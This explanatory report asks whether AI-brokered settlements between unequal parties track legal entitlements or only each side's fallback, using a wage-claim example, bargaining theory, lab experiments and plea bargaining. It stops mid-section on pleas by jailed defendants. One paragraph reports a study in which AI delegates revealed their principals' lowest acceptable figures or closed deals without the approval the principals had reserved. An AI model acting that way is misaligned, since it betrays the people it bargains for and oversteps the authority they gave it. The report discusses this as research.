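# Do AI-brokered settlements between unequal parties track what each party is entitled to?

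## What is an AI-brokered settlement, and how could one tell whether it tracks entitlements?

An AI-brokered settlement is an agreement between people or organisations in which an artificial intelligence system does part of the bargaining. A settlement ends a dispute, or fixes the terms of an exchange, without a ruling by a court or other authority. Most settlements involve no AI, as when a landlord and a tenant agree on how much of the deposit to return, or an insurer pays part of a claim and the customer drops the rest. Software has begun to take over some of this work. *Game Over* (Eidenmüller, 2024) reports that Walmart started using a chatbot in 2022 to renegotiate 89 supplier contracts, and that the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers who took part.

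Walmart and a small supplier are unequal parties, as are an insurer and a patient, or an employer and a dismissed worker. When software brokers a deal between such parties, the terms may reflect what each is entitled to, or only how badly each would fare without a deal.

### What the AI does

AI can take three roles in a settlement. A delegate bargains for one party, its principal, and can commit that principal to a deal. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment on multi-party negotiation, distinguishes a delegate, which makes moves itself, from an advisor, which recommends an offer or a reply, and a coach, which comments on a move the user has already drafted. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) points out that a person who hands a refund dispute to a delegate gives it private information, a stake in the outcome and the authority to bind her. Walmart's chatbot is also a delegate, though its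 principal is the stronger party.

An AI mediator serves all the parties. It proposes terms or steers the parties toward them, but cannot impose any. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) tested a mediator that interviews each side in confidence and then drafts a deal for both to accept or refuse.

An evaluator tells a party what its claim is worth and leaves the bargaining to others. The American Arbitration Association (2026), a non-profit provider of private dispute resolution, offers a Resolution Simulator to single parties in construction disputes. The user submits documents and receives a non-binding simulated decision. Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018), in *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, tried a different kind of evaluator in Mexico City's labour court, where nearly all the cases concern severance pay. They trained machine-learning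 models on 5,000 concluded cases and gave the parties predictions for their own case. Settlement rates doubled, but only when the worker was present to receive the prediction.

An evaluator that simulates a ruling estimates what a tribunal would award, while one trained on past outcomes may estimate what people in similar cases ended up with. In Mexico City, the law entitles a dismissed worker to at least 90 days' wages, but plaintiffs received on average about half of that. A worker who mistakes the typical outcome for her entitlement will think she is owed less than she is.

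AI systems that decide cases fall outside this report's subject. For example, the same association, under its joint name AAA-ICDR (2025), launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone. People oversee its work, but the result is a ruling rather than an agreement between the parties.

### A wage claim

The running example is an employer who owes a worker $10,000 in wages. That sum is her entitlement, meaning what she has a right to under the law, a contract or a stated moral standard, regardless of her power to enforce it. Her proof is imperfect, so she has an 80% chance of winning in court. The merits value of her claim is $8,000, which is the amount claimed times the chance that a fair hearing would award it, before costs and delay.

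Going to court would cost her $3,000 and take a year. She has rent to pay, and the wait cuts the award's worth to her to 75%. Without a deal, then, she can expect

0.75 × $8,000 − $3,000 = $3,000.

This is her fallback. Bargaining theorists call it the disagreement point, and negotiators call it the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". The employer's fallback is a loss: $8,000 in expected damages plus $2,000 for the defence, or $10,000. (The example leaves out anything the employer gains by paying late, and it assumes that both sides care only about averages.)

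Any payment between $3,000 and $10,000, the settlement range, leaves both of them better off than a trial. The share of the range that a party captures is its bargaining weight, from 0 to 1. The worker's weight is about 0.71 if she gets $8,000 and about 0.07 if she gets $3,500. Bargaining theory studies what raises or lowers this weight.

In a case like this, the merits value always lies within the range. Delay and legal fees can only lower the worker's fallback below $8,000 and raise the employer's loss above it, so a deal at $8,000 leaves neither side worse off than a trial would. There are exceptions, including some ordinary cases.

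When a claim is small, a worker's best alternative to settling may be to drop it. *PieArena* (2026), a study that ranks AI negotiators, defines a party's BATNA as the most valuable of its outside options, which include doing nothing. Suppose the employer owed $4,000 instead. The merits value would be $3,200, but suing would leave the worker $600 out of pocket (0.75 × $3,200 − $3,000), so her BATNA would be to do nothing. An employer who knows this has no financial reason to pay her anything.

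The other exception arises when losing defendants do not pay. In the Mexican records that Sadka and colleagues examined, more than half of the workers who won a judgment collected nothing, because firms moved assets to other entities, went bankrupt or paid bribes. If the employer in the example could avoid paying half of what courts order, its expected loss without a deal would fall to $6,000, and it would prefer a trial to paying $8,000. In either situation, no broker, human or artificial, can get the worker her merits value by consent alone.

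### Changing the right, then the fallback

In *Against Settlement*, the legal scholar Fiss (1984) argued that settlement terms depend on what each side can afford to spend, not only on the expected result of a trial. He described three ways in which poverty affects the terms. A poor plaintiff may be unable to gather the information needed to predict the outcome. She may need the money at once and accept less to get it. She may also be unable to pay for the litigation, in which case the defendant can work out what a trial would cost her and lower its offer by that amount. All three appear in the wage example, and none affects whether the employer owes the worker her wages. She may not know that her chances are 80%, the year's wait costs her a quarter of the award, and the suit costs $3,000.

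Comparing settlements for bigger and smaller claims will not show whether Fiss was right about a given process. Workers with bigger claims usually settle for more, but this could be because the process respects their rights or because a bigger claim also improves their fallback. If the employer owed $12,000 and nothing else changed, the worker's fallback would rise from $3,000 to $4,200 and the employer's loss from $10,000 to $11,600. Parties who looked only at their alternatives could therefore also be expected to agree on a higher figure.

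So the right and the fallback have to move separately. The table shows one way of doing it with the wage claim.

| | Starting case | Right changes, fallbacks fixed | Worker's fallback changes, right fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer owes | $10,000 | $12,000 | $10,000 |
| Merits value | $8,000 | $9,600 | $8,000 |
| Share of the award's worth left after a year | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Worker's cost of suing | $3,000 | $4,200 | $3,000 |
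| Worker's fallback | $3,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Employer's cost of defence | $2,000 | $400 | $2,000 |
| Employer's loss without a deal | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

A settlement tracks entitlements if the payment rises when the employer owes more and stays the same when the worker only becomes more desperate. If the payment instead stays the same when the employer owes more (the middle column) and drops when the worker is more desperate (the last column), the parties are bargaining over their fallbacks, and the worker's right has no separate effect on the payment. Real results will often be mixed, so it helps to compare how much the payment changes per dollar of change in the merits value and per dollar of change in the fallback.

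This test is fairly easy to run with AI, because a researcher can give the same system the same dispute hundreds of times and change one figure. Nobody can run it cleanly with human litigants, since no two workers bring the same case. Liu used a related design to study tactics rather than rights, running each of 252 bargaining situations with the other side behaving in seven different ways.

The right-hand column also reflects deliberate choices by the parties. Eidenmüller expects large businesses to use AI to find better fallbacks for themselves and to worsen the other side's, which shifts the range of possible settlements before anyone makes an offer. If settlements follow fallbacks, those businesses will get better terms by doing this.

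Tracking measures how a proposed settlement changes with the merits value, not how large it is. A mediator that always proposed 40% of the merits value would pass the test perfectly. It would offer the worker $3,200 in the starting case and $3,840 when the employer owed more, and her rent would not affect the offer. Yet she would receive less than half of what a fair hearing would award on average. A full assessment should therefore also measure how far the settlement is from the merits value.

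### Why satisfaction, closed deals and joint gains do not settle it

Studies of AI in negotiation mostly report whether people liked the settlement, how often they reached one, and whether both sides gained, all of which are easier to measure than whether each party got what it was entitled to. Yang and Nyarko's experiment shows how far these measures can rise without any change in the price.

In one experiment, 344 people negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In half of the conditions, the first agreement was final. In the other half, an AI mediator interviewed the buyer and seller separately after they had agreed, then proposed a replacement that took effect only if both accepted. Both accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. Satisfaction with the final agreement averaged 5.64 on a seven-point scale with the mediator and 4.90 without, and people also rated the mediated agreements as fairer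 to both sides (5.55 against 4.84). Yet in 73 of the 75 pairs, the mediator proposed the same price the pair had already agreed. It added terms such as payment timing, transfer logistics and assurances.

Some of the effect may also come from the attention of being interviewed, since the control group had no comparable conversation. The mediator had good reason to leave the price alone, because people talk more freely once it is fixed. But a seller who had agreed to too low a price for the domain would have left more satisfied without receiving any more money. The same could happen to the worker. Suppose she has agreed to $3,500, and a mediator then adds payment within the week and a letter of reference. Both sides gain and both accept, but she still gets less than half of the merits value. A joint gain is measured from a starting point, and if that starting point was a bad bargain, the improved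 deal can be one too.

A high settlement rate is even weaker evidence that settlements track entitlements, because a deal at $3,001 counts the same as a deal at $8,000. Liu found something similar for a less demanding standard than entitlement, whether a delegate serves its own principal properly. Across 17 AI models, those that closed more deals tended to be more faithful to their principals, but 48% of all agreements still involved a breach of at least one duty to the principal, such as revealing her lowest acceptable figure or accepting a deal without the approval she had reserved for herself.

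### When there is no agreed yardstick

The amount the employer owes is given in the wage example, but real parties seldom know it. In Mexico City, workers' and employers' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to far more than 100%, so in many cases at least one side was wrong about the merits. Some employers there also make new staff sign an undated resignation letter, then fill in the date after firing them. A court that believes the letter will give the worker less than she is due. The merits value therefore refers to a fair hearing rather than the one actually available, which makes it harder to establish.

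People may also disagree about which standard applies. *Constructive Confrontation* quotes the negotiation scholars Ury, Brett and Goldberg, who distinguish rights based on law or contract from rights based on socially accepted standards of behaviour. UCR Ombuds' *Interests, Rights and Power* (2021), a short guide from a university's dispute office, lists the need to agree on a standard as a weakness of any appeal to rights, and raises the possibility that rights themselves express power. For example, a statute that strong employers helped to write may set a low minimum wage. A settlement can track that statute and still fall short of a moral standard, so anyone who reports whether a settlement tracks entitlements has to say which standard they used.

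In some bargains, the law does not entitle either party to a particular outcome. The International Labour Organization's guidelines, *Labour Dispute Systems*, distinguish rights disputes from interest disputes. A rights dispute concerns an existing entitlement under the law, a collective agreement or an employment contract, as the wage claim does. An interest dispute concerns future terms, such as next year's pay rise. Sales of second-hand goods resemble interest disputes because no statute sets the correct price. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial market run by AI delegates, the same broken bicycle sold for $65 or $38 depending on which model sold it.

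When no standard determines what each party is entitled to, half of the test can't be run, because there is no right to vary. One can still change a party's fallback or swap the AI model and see whether the price changes. But a price that depends on the seller's need for cash violates nobody's entitlement unless someone first defends a standard that the price ought to meet, such as an equal split of the gains. Legal minimums still apply, so an employer may bargain hard over a pay rise but may not pay less than the minimum wage.

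### Plea bargaining as evidence

In a plea bargain, a criminal defendant pleads guilty and gives up the right to a trial, and in return the prosecutor reduces the charges or seeks a lighter sentence. Courts and researchers have studied these settlements between a weak party and the state for decades. They are informative because the entitlement is sometimes clear: an innocent person has a right to an acquittal. If she pleads guilty because she fears a much longer sentence after a trial, the deal tracks her fallback rather than her right. Fiss called civil settlement "the civil analogue of plea bargaining" because he thought consent was often coerced in both. *The Public Value of Settlement*, a sceptical reply, gives the example of two motorists after a minor collision, whom nobody wants to see litigate for the rest of their lives. The example is a good reason not to treat every settlement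 as coerced, but the motorists are roughly equal, and the parties in the cases that worried Fiss were not. A sharper difference between plea bargains and civil settlements is that a prosecutor chooses the charges and so can worsen the defendant's fallback directly, whereas an employer who owes wages has to do so indirectly, for example through delay and expense.

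## In bargaining, do rights set the split or only fallbacks?

The worker in the wage example has a fallback of $3,000, and her employer would lose $10,000 without a deal, so the settlement range is $7,000 wide. Bargaining theorists try to predict where in that range two such parties will settle, and their standard models use little more than the fallbacks.

### Nash's solution

The best-known model is more than 75 years old. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, argued that rational bargainers will choose the terms that maximise the product of their gains, where each party's gain is what it gets beyond its fallback. If the payment is p, the worker gains p − $3,000 and the employer gains $10,000 − p. The product

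(p − 3,000) × (10,000 − p)

is largest at p = $6,500, halfway along the range, where each side gains $3,500. At the merits value of $8,000 the worker would gain $5,000 and the employer $2,000, and the product would be smaller (10 million against 12.25 million).

Nash derived this rule from four conditions, or axioms, and proved that no other rule satisfies them all. Bargainers leave no gain unclaimed (efficiency). If their positions are interchangeable, they gain equally (symmetry). The scale used to measure each party's satisfaction makes no difference (scale invariance). If they would choose $6,500 from the whole range, they would still choose it after a new law ruled out payments above $9,000 (independence of irrelevant alternatives). Critics have mostly attacked the last condition, and some rival solutions replace it. The choice of solution hardly matters for the wage claim. Anbarci and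 Feltovich (2017) point out in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* that the well-known solutions all give the same answer when two people split a fixed sum and care only about average payoffs.

None of Nash's conditions concerns who owes what to whom. Kibris (2008) describes how a researcher reduces a negotiation to only the possible payoffs and the payoffs from disagreement. A second worker might already have been paid in full but hold a forged timesheet that would convince a court 80% of the time. If she faces the same fees and delay as the first worker, her fallback is also $3,000 and her employer's loss is also $10,000, so Nash's solution gives her $6,500 too.

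The tracking test therefore shows that a bigger right doesn't, by itself, raise the worker's payment. If the employer owes $12,000 but the fallbacks stay fixed, the payment stays at $6,500. If delay halves what the award is worth to her, her fallback drops to $1,000 and the payment drops to $5,500. The payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar her fallback drops.

### Patience and outside options

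The symmetry condition is hard to defend for a worker and a large employer. Theorists who drop it get a weighted version of the solution, in which the worker receives her fallback plus a share of the range equal to her bargaining weight. With a weight of 0.3, she gets $3,000 + 0.3 × $7,000 = $5,100. The weight is an input to the formula, which provides no reason to choose 0.3 over 0.5.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein offered an explanation in 1982. In his model, one party makes an offer, and the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer after a delay. This can continue indefinitely, but delay makes any sum worth less to both parties. Each proposer therefore offers the other party just enough to make accepting as good as waiting to make the next offer. Suppose each round of delay reduces the value by 10% for both parties. If the first proposer keeps a share x, the other must get 0.9x, because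 that is what being the next proposer is worth today. The two shares add up to 1, so x is about 53%.

As the rounds get shorter, the advantage of going first disappears, and the split depends on how impatient each side is. A bargainer who is about 2.3 times as impatient as the other side ends up with a weight of 0.3. The worker's overdue rent can therefore lower both her fallback and her weight. It makes a judgment in a year's time worth less to her, and it makes a week of haggling more painful.

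Bargainers in Rubinstein's model have no alternative to dealing with each other. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested what happens when they do. Economists had often used the outside option as the fallback in Nash's formula. Binmore and colleagues argued that an outside option should make no difference unless the bargainer would take it, because a threat to leave for something worse than the deal on offer is not believable. Their experiment supported this prediction over the usual method.

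Suppose the disputed $10,000 sits in an account that neither side can touch until they agree, and that both are equally patient. With no court to go to, they would take $5,000 each. If the worker could go to a trial worth $3,000 to her, she would still get $5,000, because she would not leave a $5,000 deal for it. Nash's formula would give her $6,500. If the trial were worth $6,000 to her, she would get exactly $6,000, because the employer would have to match it.

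In the account example, the payment also stays at $5,000 if her fallback falls from $3,000 to $1,000. That passes half of the tracking test for the wrong reason, because the payment would not rise if her right were stronger either. Finding that small changes in a party's fallback do not affect settlements therefore does not show that rights affect them.

Most employers in a wage dispute are in a better position than this because they hold the money during the talks, so they lose nothing from an impasse. If the worker can break off and sue only in reply to an offer, the employer can capture the whole range by offering the $3,000 that makes her just willing to stay.

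### The shadow of the law

Rights still matter in these models because a court may enforce them. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Mnookin and Kornhauser, 1979) makes this point about divorce. Most divorcing couples never ask a judge to decide anything, but each spouse knows roughly what a judge would order. The paper calls these expected rulings "bargaining chips". Neither spouse will knowingly accept less than a trial would bring, after costs.

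In the wage example, if the employer owed $12,000 and the legal costs stayed the same, Nash's solution would give $7,900, halfway between the new fallback of $4,200 and the new loss of $11,600. The settlement would rise by $1,400 when the merits value rose by $1,600. All of that increase comes through the threat of a trial, though an observer might conclude from it that the process respects the worker's right quite well.

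The settlement is closer to the merits value when a trial would cost the two sides similar amounts. Relative to the merits value of $8,000, a trial would leave the worker $5,000 worse off ($3,000 in fees and $2,000 from delay) and the employer $2,000 worse off. With equal bargaining weights, the settlement falls short of the merits value by half the difference, or $1,500, so they settle at $6,500. If a union paid the worker's fees, a trial would cost each side $2,000 and they would settle at $8,000.

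Two equal parties who look only at their fallbacks can still arrive at the merits value. In Mnookin and Kornhauser's example, a couple must divide $10,000 of shares, a court would certainly give each spouse half, and a trial would cost each of them $1,000. They will normally settle at $5,000 each. But if the trial cost the wife $3,000, her fallback would be $2,000 while her husband's would still be $4,000, and Nash's solution would give her only $4,000, even though the law would still entitle her to half.

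The threat of a trial also has to be credible. If the worker cannot raise the money to sue, and the employer knows this, the employer loses nothing without a deal and need not pay her anything. It would be a mistake to predict a $5,000 settlement by setting her fallback at zero and leaving the employer's loss at $10,000, because the employer loses that amount only if she sues.

Empty threats can still work on people who do not recognise them as empty. In the shares example, the husband might threaten to go to court unless his wife accepts $4,500. He would get only $4,000 there, so a wife with a good lawyer can recognise the bluff and refuse. She might give in if she believed he was spiteful enough to sue at a loss. Mnookin and Kornhauser also describe a father who pretends to want custody so that the mother, who cannot bear the risk of losing the child, will accept less money. Fear of risk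 lowers a party's fallback even if the odds in court are good. In the wage example, a worker who dreads the 20% chance of paying $3,000 for nothing would settle for less than $3,000.

Mnookin and Kornhauser thought expected rulings were only part of what shapes a divorce settlement. They listed five influences: what the parents want, what the law would give each of them, how uncertain that legal outcome is, what the dispute costs and who can bear those costs, and bluffing. They also observed that spouses and their lawyers appeal to legal and social norms as well as making threats. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, which analyzes interviews with a small sample of recently divorced men and women, treats the strength of the law's influence as an open question. It hypothesizes that the influence depends on how people frame their claims, how they use lawyers, and whom they turn to for information.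 Information matters because a right does not improve a party's bargaining position if she has never heard of it.

### Rules that take claims as an input

Other theorists put claims directly into the model. Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, surveys work on claims problems, in which there is not enough of something to honour everyone's claims on it. Suppose a bankrupt firm has $9,000 left and owes $10,000 to a worker and $5,000 to a supplier. The proportional rule pays them $6,000 and $3,000. The constrained equal awards rule pays both the same amount, up to the size of their claims, so each gets $4,500. The constrained equal losses rule makes both bear the same loss, as far as possible, so they get $7,000 and $2,000. The rules reflect different ideas of fairness, but under all of them the payments depend on the claims and not on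 how desperate either party is.

Barry O'Neill in 1982, and Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler in 1985, traced some of these ideas to the Talmud. In one passage, two people hold a garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half. The second has conceded half to the first, so they divide only the other half equally, and the first gets three quarters of the garment. By the same reasoning, if the worker claims $10,000 and the employer admits owing $4,000, she gets the $4,000 plus half of the disputed $6,000, or $7,000.

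A rule that ignores fallbacks can produce a proposal that one side will refuse. Chun and Thomson (1992), in *Bargaining problems with claims*, therefore combined the two approaches by adding to Nash's model a point that represents the two parties' claims, which cannot both be met in full. Karos stresses that a claim differs from a fallback, because a person may well accept a deal that does not satisfy her claim. In Chun and Thomson's proportional solution, each party gets the same fraction of the gain it claims over its fallback.

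The worker claims $10,000, which is $7,000 more than her fallback. If the employer asserts that it owes $4,000, it claims to be $6,000 better off than without a deal. The claimed gains add up to $13,000, and there is only $7,000 to share. So the worker gets

$3,000 + $7,000 × 7/13 ≈ $6,769.

If the employer says it owes nothing, its claimed gain rises to $10,000, and the payment falls to $3,000 + $7,000 × 7/17, or about $5,882. Denying the whole debt instead of part of it saves the employer $887.

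The table applies each rule to the three cases of the tracking test. Every row except the last assumes that the worker claims exactly what the employer owes her.

| Rule | Starting case | Employer owes $12,000, fallbacks fixed | Worker's fallback drops to $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, equal weights | $6,500 | $6,500 | $5,500 |
| Nash, worker's weight 0.3 | $5,100 | $5,100 | $3,700 |
| Garment rule, employer admits $4,000 | $7,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 |
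| Proportional solution, employer admits $4,000 | $6,769 | $7,200 | $6,400 |
| Proportional solution, both claims equal the merits value | $8,000 | $9,600 | $8,000 |

The garment rule appears to pass, but it responds to what people claim, so the worker could get the same extra $1,000 by claiming $12,000 when the employer owes her $10,000. The proportional solution has this weakness too, and it still responds a little to her desperation. Both rules favour whoever exaggerates more unless somebody checks the claims, as a court can in a bankruptcy before dividing the assets.

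In the last row, an assessor has replaced both parties' assertions with the claim's merits value. The payment then equals the merits value whatever happens to the worker's fallback, as long as the merits value stays within the settlement range. But if the assessor is wrong, the settlement will be wrong by the same amount. And an employer that expects to pay $6,500 after ordinary bargaining has no selfish reason to agree to a rule that makes it pay $8,000.

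### Should a stronger threat earn a better deal?

Nash's solution can serve as a prediction or as advice to a fair-minded arbitrator. Using it as a prediction is not morally objectionable. The moral dispute is about using it, or something like it, to say what the parties ought to get.

In 1955 the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite tried to divide playing time fairly between two neighbours, a pianist and a trumpeter, who can hear each other through the wall and want to play at the same hour. The trumpeter minds less than the pianist when both play at once, so his threat to play regardless is stronger, and Braithwaite's solution gave him more evenings. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a division according to "threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. He argued that principles of justice must rank people's claims by relevant facts about them and their situation, and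 that the capacity to intimidate is not one of them. Rawls wanted people to choose their principles as if they did not know their own place in society, so that nobody could bargain from strength.

By this standard, the gap between $8,000 and $6,500 in the wage example is unjustified. It exists because a trial would hurt the worker more than the employer, and that is not a reason to pay her less.

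In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier thought that bargaining could still be a foundation for morality if the parties first gave up whatever they had gained by making the others worse off. In his example, masters free their slaves and offer them an agreement to go on serving, which would spare everyone the burden of coercion. Once the coercion ends, the former slaves have no reason to keep to those terms. The masters' earlier power over them should never have counted as part of the starting point for bargaining.

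The employer that withholds wages has also gained by making someone worse off. Undoing that gain before the bargaining starts gives the worker her $10,000 and leaves nothing to bargain over. Her weak evidence doesn't matter, since the starting point depends on what the employer took rather than on what she can prove. But Gauthier's condition removes only advantages that one party obtained at the other's expense. If the two were negotiating next year's pay, and the worker was poor through no fault of the employer, her need for cash would still lower her wage.

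Brian Barry attacked this position in *Theories of Justice* (1989). He distinguished justice as mutual advantage, in which fair terms are those that self-interested people would agree on given their bargaining power, from justice as impartiality, in which fair terms are those that people could reasonably accept without using that power. Barry argued that mutual-advantage theories don't protect people who have nothing to offer or to threaten with. He also thought that correcting the starting point requires a moral argument from outside the bargain, because a strong party that profits from its threats has no selfish reason to give them up. Someone who accepts such an argument for excluding stolen advantages then has to explain why inherited or lucky ones should count.

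Barry's objection seems right about justice, but fallbacks still matter in practice. If an arbitrator recommends terms outside the settlement range, one party will walk away, and the worker may then be worse off than under an unfair deal. On the wage claim, the three philosophers would probably agree that the employer should pay what it owes. They would disagree about the pay rise, where the law doesn't entitle the worker to a specific amount.

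### What people do in experiments

Human bargainers often depart from Nash's solution. Hoffman and Spitzer ran an experiment, described in their later paper *Entitlements, Rights, and Fairness* (1985), in which two people could share $14 if they agreed on a split. If they didn't agree, the winner of a coin toss could take $12 and leave the other with nothing. Nash's solution gives the winner $13, the $12 fallback plus half of the $2 gain from agreeing. *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues, 1991) reports that all 12 pairs split the $14 equally, so every winner accepted $5 less than he or she could have taken alone. However, the pairs bargained face to face and had to sign a joint record of the deal, so embarrassment may have played a part.

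Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, measured the effect of fallbacks more precisely and without revealing who was bargaining with whom. Participants bargained repeatedly against changing opponents, with fallbacks drawn at random from 5% to 45% of the sum at stake. Both sides knew the sum and both fallbacks. In theory, a party should gain 50 cents from each extra dollar in its own fallback and lose 50 cents from each extra dollar in its opponent's. Both effects were about 30 cents when people could exchange offers freely, and about 20 cents when each side made a single demand without seeing the other's. A simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs could explain this weak response, but risk aversion could not.

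At 30 cents per dollar of lost fallback, the worker whose fallback drops by $2,000 would lose about $600 in the settlement, instead of the $1,000 that Nash's solution predicts. An AI delegate bargaining against her that fully exploited her weaker position would take the other $400.

The result holds beyond one laboratory. Kahn and Murnighan's *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (1993) tested 32 combinations of five features of the bargaining situation, including the costs of delay and the availability of outside options. The exact predictions largely failed, but behaviour tended to shift in the predicted direction. According to Anbarci and Feltovich's later review, the shifts were between 48% and 88% of the predicted size, depending on the measure.

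The attraction of an equal split keeps people from fully exploiting a stronger fallback. In their 2017 experiment, Anbarci and Feltovich had 176 participants earn their fallbacks by encoding words into numbers, at £0.15 a word, before bargaining over £10. In about a quarter of the pairs, one person earned a fallback of more than £5, so an equal split would have left that person worse off than no agreement. Among pairs who could make offers freely, 42% of agreements were equal splits when neither fallback exceeded £5, and the response to fallbacks was about 68% of the predicted level. When one fallback exceeded £5, only 8% were equal splits, and the response rose to 87%, which was statistically indistinguishable from full exploitation. The equal-split norm therefore protected the weaker side less when the other side's fallback was worth more than half the total.

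An equal split also does not depend on rights. If the worker and the employer split the disputed $10,000 equally, she would get $5,000, which is even further from the merits value than the $6,500 she would get under the Nash solution.

#### Earning a strong position

Hoffman and Spitzer suspected that the coin toss had made people generous because winning it didn't make anyone deserve the stronger position. In their 1985 experiment, some participants won that position in a game of skill and were told in the instructions that they had earned it. Only 4 of 22 pairs then split equally. Hoffman and colleagues put the stronger party's average at $12.52, while Anbarci and Feltovich report that it was still below the $12 or so available without a deal. Both are below the predicted $13.

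Hoffman and colleagues found a similar pattern in the ultimatum game, where one person proposes a split of $10 and both get nothing if the other refuses. Proposers who had won their role in a current-events quiz offered less than those who got it by chance. The difference was statistically significant when the instructions described the task as dividing $10, but not when they described it as a sale. The finding became influential, but *The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game* reports that two laboratory experiments and one online experiment, with over 1,250 participants in total, did not reproduce it.

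Hoffman and colleagues also tested how much people give when the recipient cannot refuse and nobody, including the experimenter, can find out what each person gave. About two thirds of the givers kept everything, and only 2 of 36 gave half. The researchers concluded that much apparent fairness in bargaining comes from people's expectations about how others will react. If so, a weaker party should not count on fairness when nobody can observe how the stronger party bargains.

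#### Earning a claim

In all these experiments, people earned a stronger bargaining position, which in a dispute would correspond to a better lawyer rather than a better case. Fewer researchers have given people unequal claims but equal fallbacks, the human counterpart of changing what the employer owes while holding the fallbacks fixed. In *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, Gächter and Riedl (2003) did this with 45 pairs of students in Vienna.

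The students worked in pairs, playing two department heads with a joint salary budget of 2,490 points, worth about €18. Each pair took a general knowledge quiz, and the better performer earned a claim to 1,660 points and the other a claim to 830. Two dice then decided whether the firm could pay in full. Eleven times out of twelve it could not, and the budget shrank to 2,050 points. The pair had 15 minutes to agree on a division by exchanging offers and messages over a computer network. If they failed, each got only the fee for showing up.

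Since the old claims no longer had any force and the fallbacks were equal, Nash's solution predicts an equal split. In earlier experiments with equal fallbacks and no claims, nearly everyone had split equally. In this experiment, only 11% of agreements were equal splits. The quiz winners received 60.5% on average, and the most common agreement gave them 67%, in proportion to the claims.

The rules for claims problems fit these results better than Nash's solution does. The proportional rule would give the winner 66.7%, and constrained equal losses would give the winner 70.2%. Constrained equal awards would give the loser the full 830 points and the winner 59.5%. The average agreement is closest to constrained equal awards, but the most common agreement is closest to the proportional rule, so it isn't clear from the experiment which rule fits best.

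Even the losers thought the winners should get more. Before the bargaining, Gächter and Riedl privately asked everyone what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. On average, winners said 64.0% for the winner, and losers said 61.6%. People bargained strategically around these figures. Winners who made an opening offer asked for 71.6% on average, and losers who made one offered the winner 52.4%. But pairs with compatible ideas of fairness agreed after 435 seconds on average, compared with 737 seconds for pairs whose ideas clashed.

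This is good evidence that a claim can affect a settlement without changing anyone's fallback. But it comes from students bargaining over small sums, and the comparison with people who had no claims relies on other researchers' experiments. The claims were also unusually clear, because both students knew who had won the quiz and how much the win had been worth. An employer that disputes the hours worked, or denies owing anything, may not feel obliged to honor a worker's claim.

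Gächter and Riedl made the fallbacks equal so that the two sides would differ only in their claims. Much less is known about parties with unequal power. Gantner and Oexl (2023) consider it well established that entitlements matter in bargaining, but they argue that in one-off decisions, how much attention people pay to each other's moral rights may depend on who has the power to decide. They also argue that fairness can restrain the stronger party only if the people involved care enough about it.

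## Why do innocent defendants accept plea offers?

About 95% of felony convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, according to *Innocents Who Plead Guilty* (2015), by the National Registry of Exonerations, a database of people cleared after a conviction. Some defendants who plead guilty are innocent and entitled to an acquittal, but pleading guilty can make sense given their alternatives.

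### The choice

The standard model of plea decisions compares two sentences. As Burke, Wilford and Yang (2025) explain in *Understanding Attorneys' Plea Advice*, the defendant multiplies her chance of conviction by the sentence she would get after a trial, and accepts the offer if it is lower than the result. Waiting for a trial also has a cost, so the full rule is to accept if

offered sentence < chance of conviction × trial sentence + cost of waiting.

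The right-hand side is her fallback.

Suppose the sentence after a trial is 60 months, leaving aside the wait for trial for now. An innocent defendant with a 20% risk of conviction has an expected sentence of 12 months (0.2 × 60), and a guilty one with an 80% risk has an expected sentence of 48 months. An offer of 6 months is better than a trial for both of them, so both plead guilty. Only the guilty defendant would accept an offer of 20 months.

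A prosecutor who wanted pleas only from guilty people could therefore offer something between 12 and 48 months. But she often doesn't know who is innocent, and she may want a conviction most when she is likely to lose at trial. *When pleas precede evidence* (Wilford, Gonzales and Khairalla, 2024) points out that in this model a prosecutor with a weak case should offer a larger discount. If cases against innocent people are weaker on average, innocent people will tend to get the largest discounts.

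The prosecutor can also increase the threatened sentence. The gap between the sentence offered for a guilty plea and the sentence expected after conviction at trial is called the trial penalty. With an offer of 6 months, it is 54 months. If the prosecutor adds a charge that doubles the trial sentence to 120 months, both defendants will accept twice as much:

| Sentence after a trial | Longest offer the innocent defendant accepts (20% risk) | Longest offer the guilty defendant accepts (80% risk) |
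|---|---|---|
| 60 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| 120 months | 24 months | 96 months |

The innocent defendant now accepts the 20-month offer she would have refused before. Her right to an acquittal and her chance of getting one haven't changed, so by the tracking test, the deal has followed her fallback rather than her entitlement.

Burke and colleagues tested the effect of the threatened sentence on 403 practising American lawyers. Each lawyer watched an animated case in which a client faced a drug charge, and a flashback showed whether he had accepted the drugs. The client faced 2, 4 or 20 years if convicted at trial. The 20-year sentence represented overcharging, in which a prosecutor charges a more serious offence than the evidence may support. The longest plea sentence the lawyers found acceptable averaged 8, 14 and 53 months respectively, so a tenfold increase in the threatened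 sentence raised the acceptable one more than sixfold. A longer threatened sentence also raised the acceptable sentence for innocent clients, but by less.

The actual offer was always half of the trial sentence. Only 30% of the lawyers recommended taking it when it meant ten years in prison, compared with 47% when it meant one year. So people accept longer plea sentences when the possible trial sentence is longer, but they are less likely to accept an offer that rises in proportion to it.

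### Pleading guilty to go home

For minor charges, the wait for trial can matter more than the sentence. Suppose a woman is in jail because she cannot pay her bail. Her trial is 60 days away, she has a 20% chance of conviction, and the sentence would be 30 days. The prosecutor offers her time served, so she can plead guilty and go home today.

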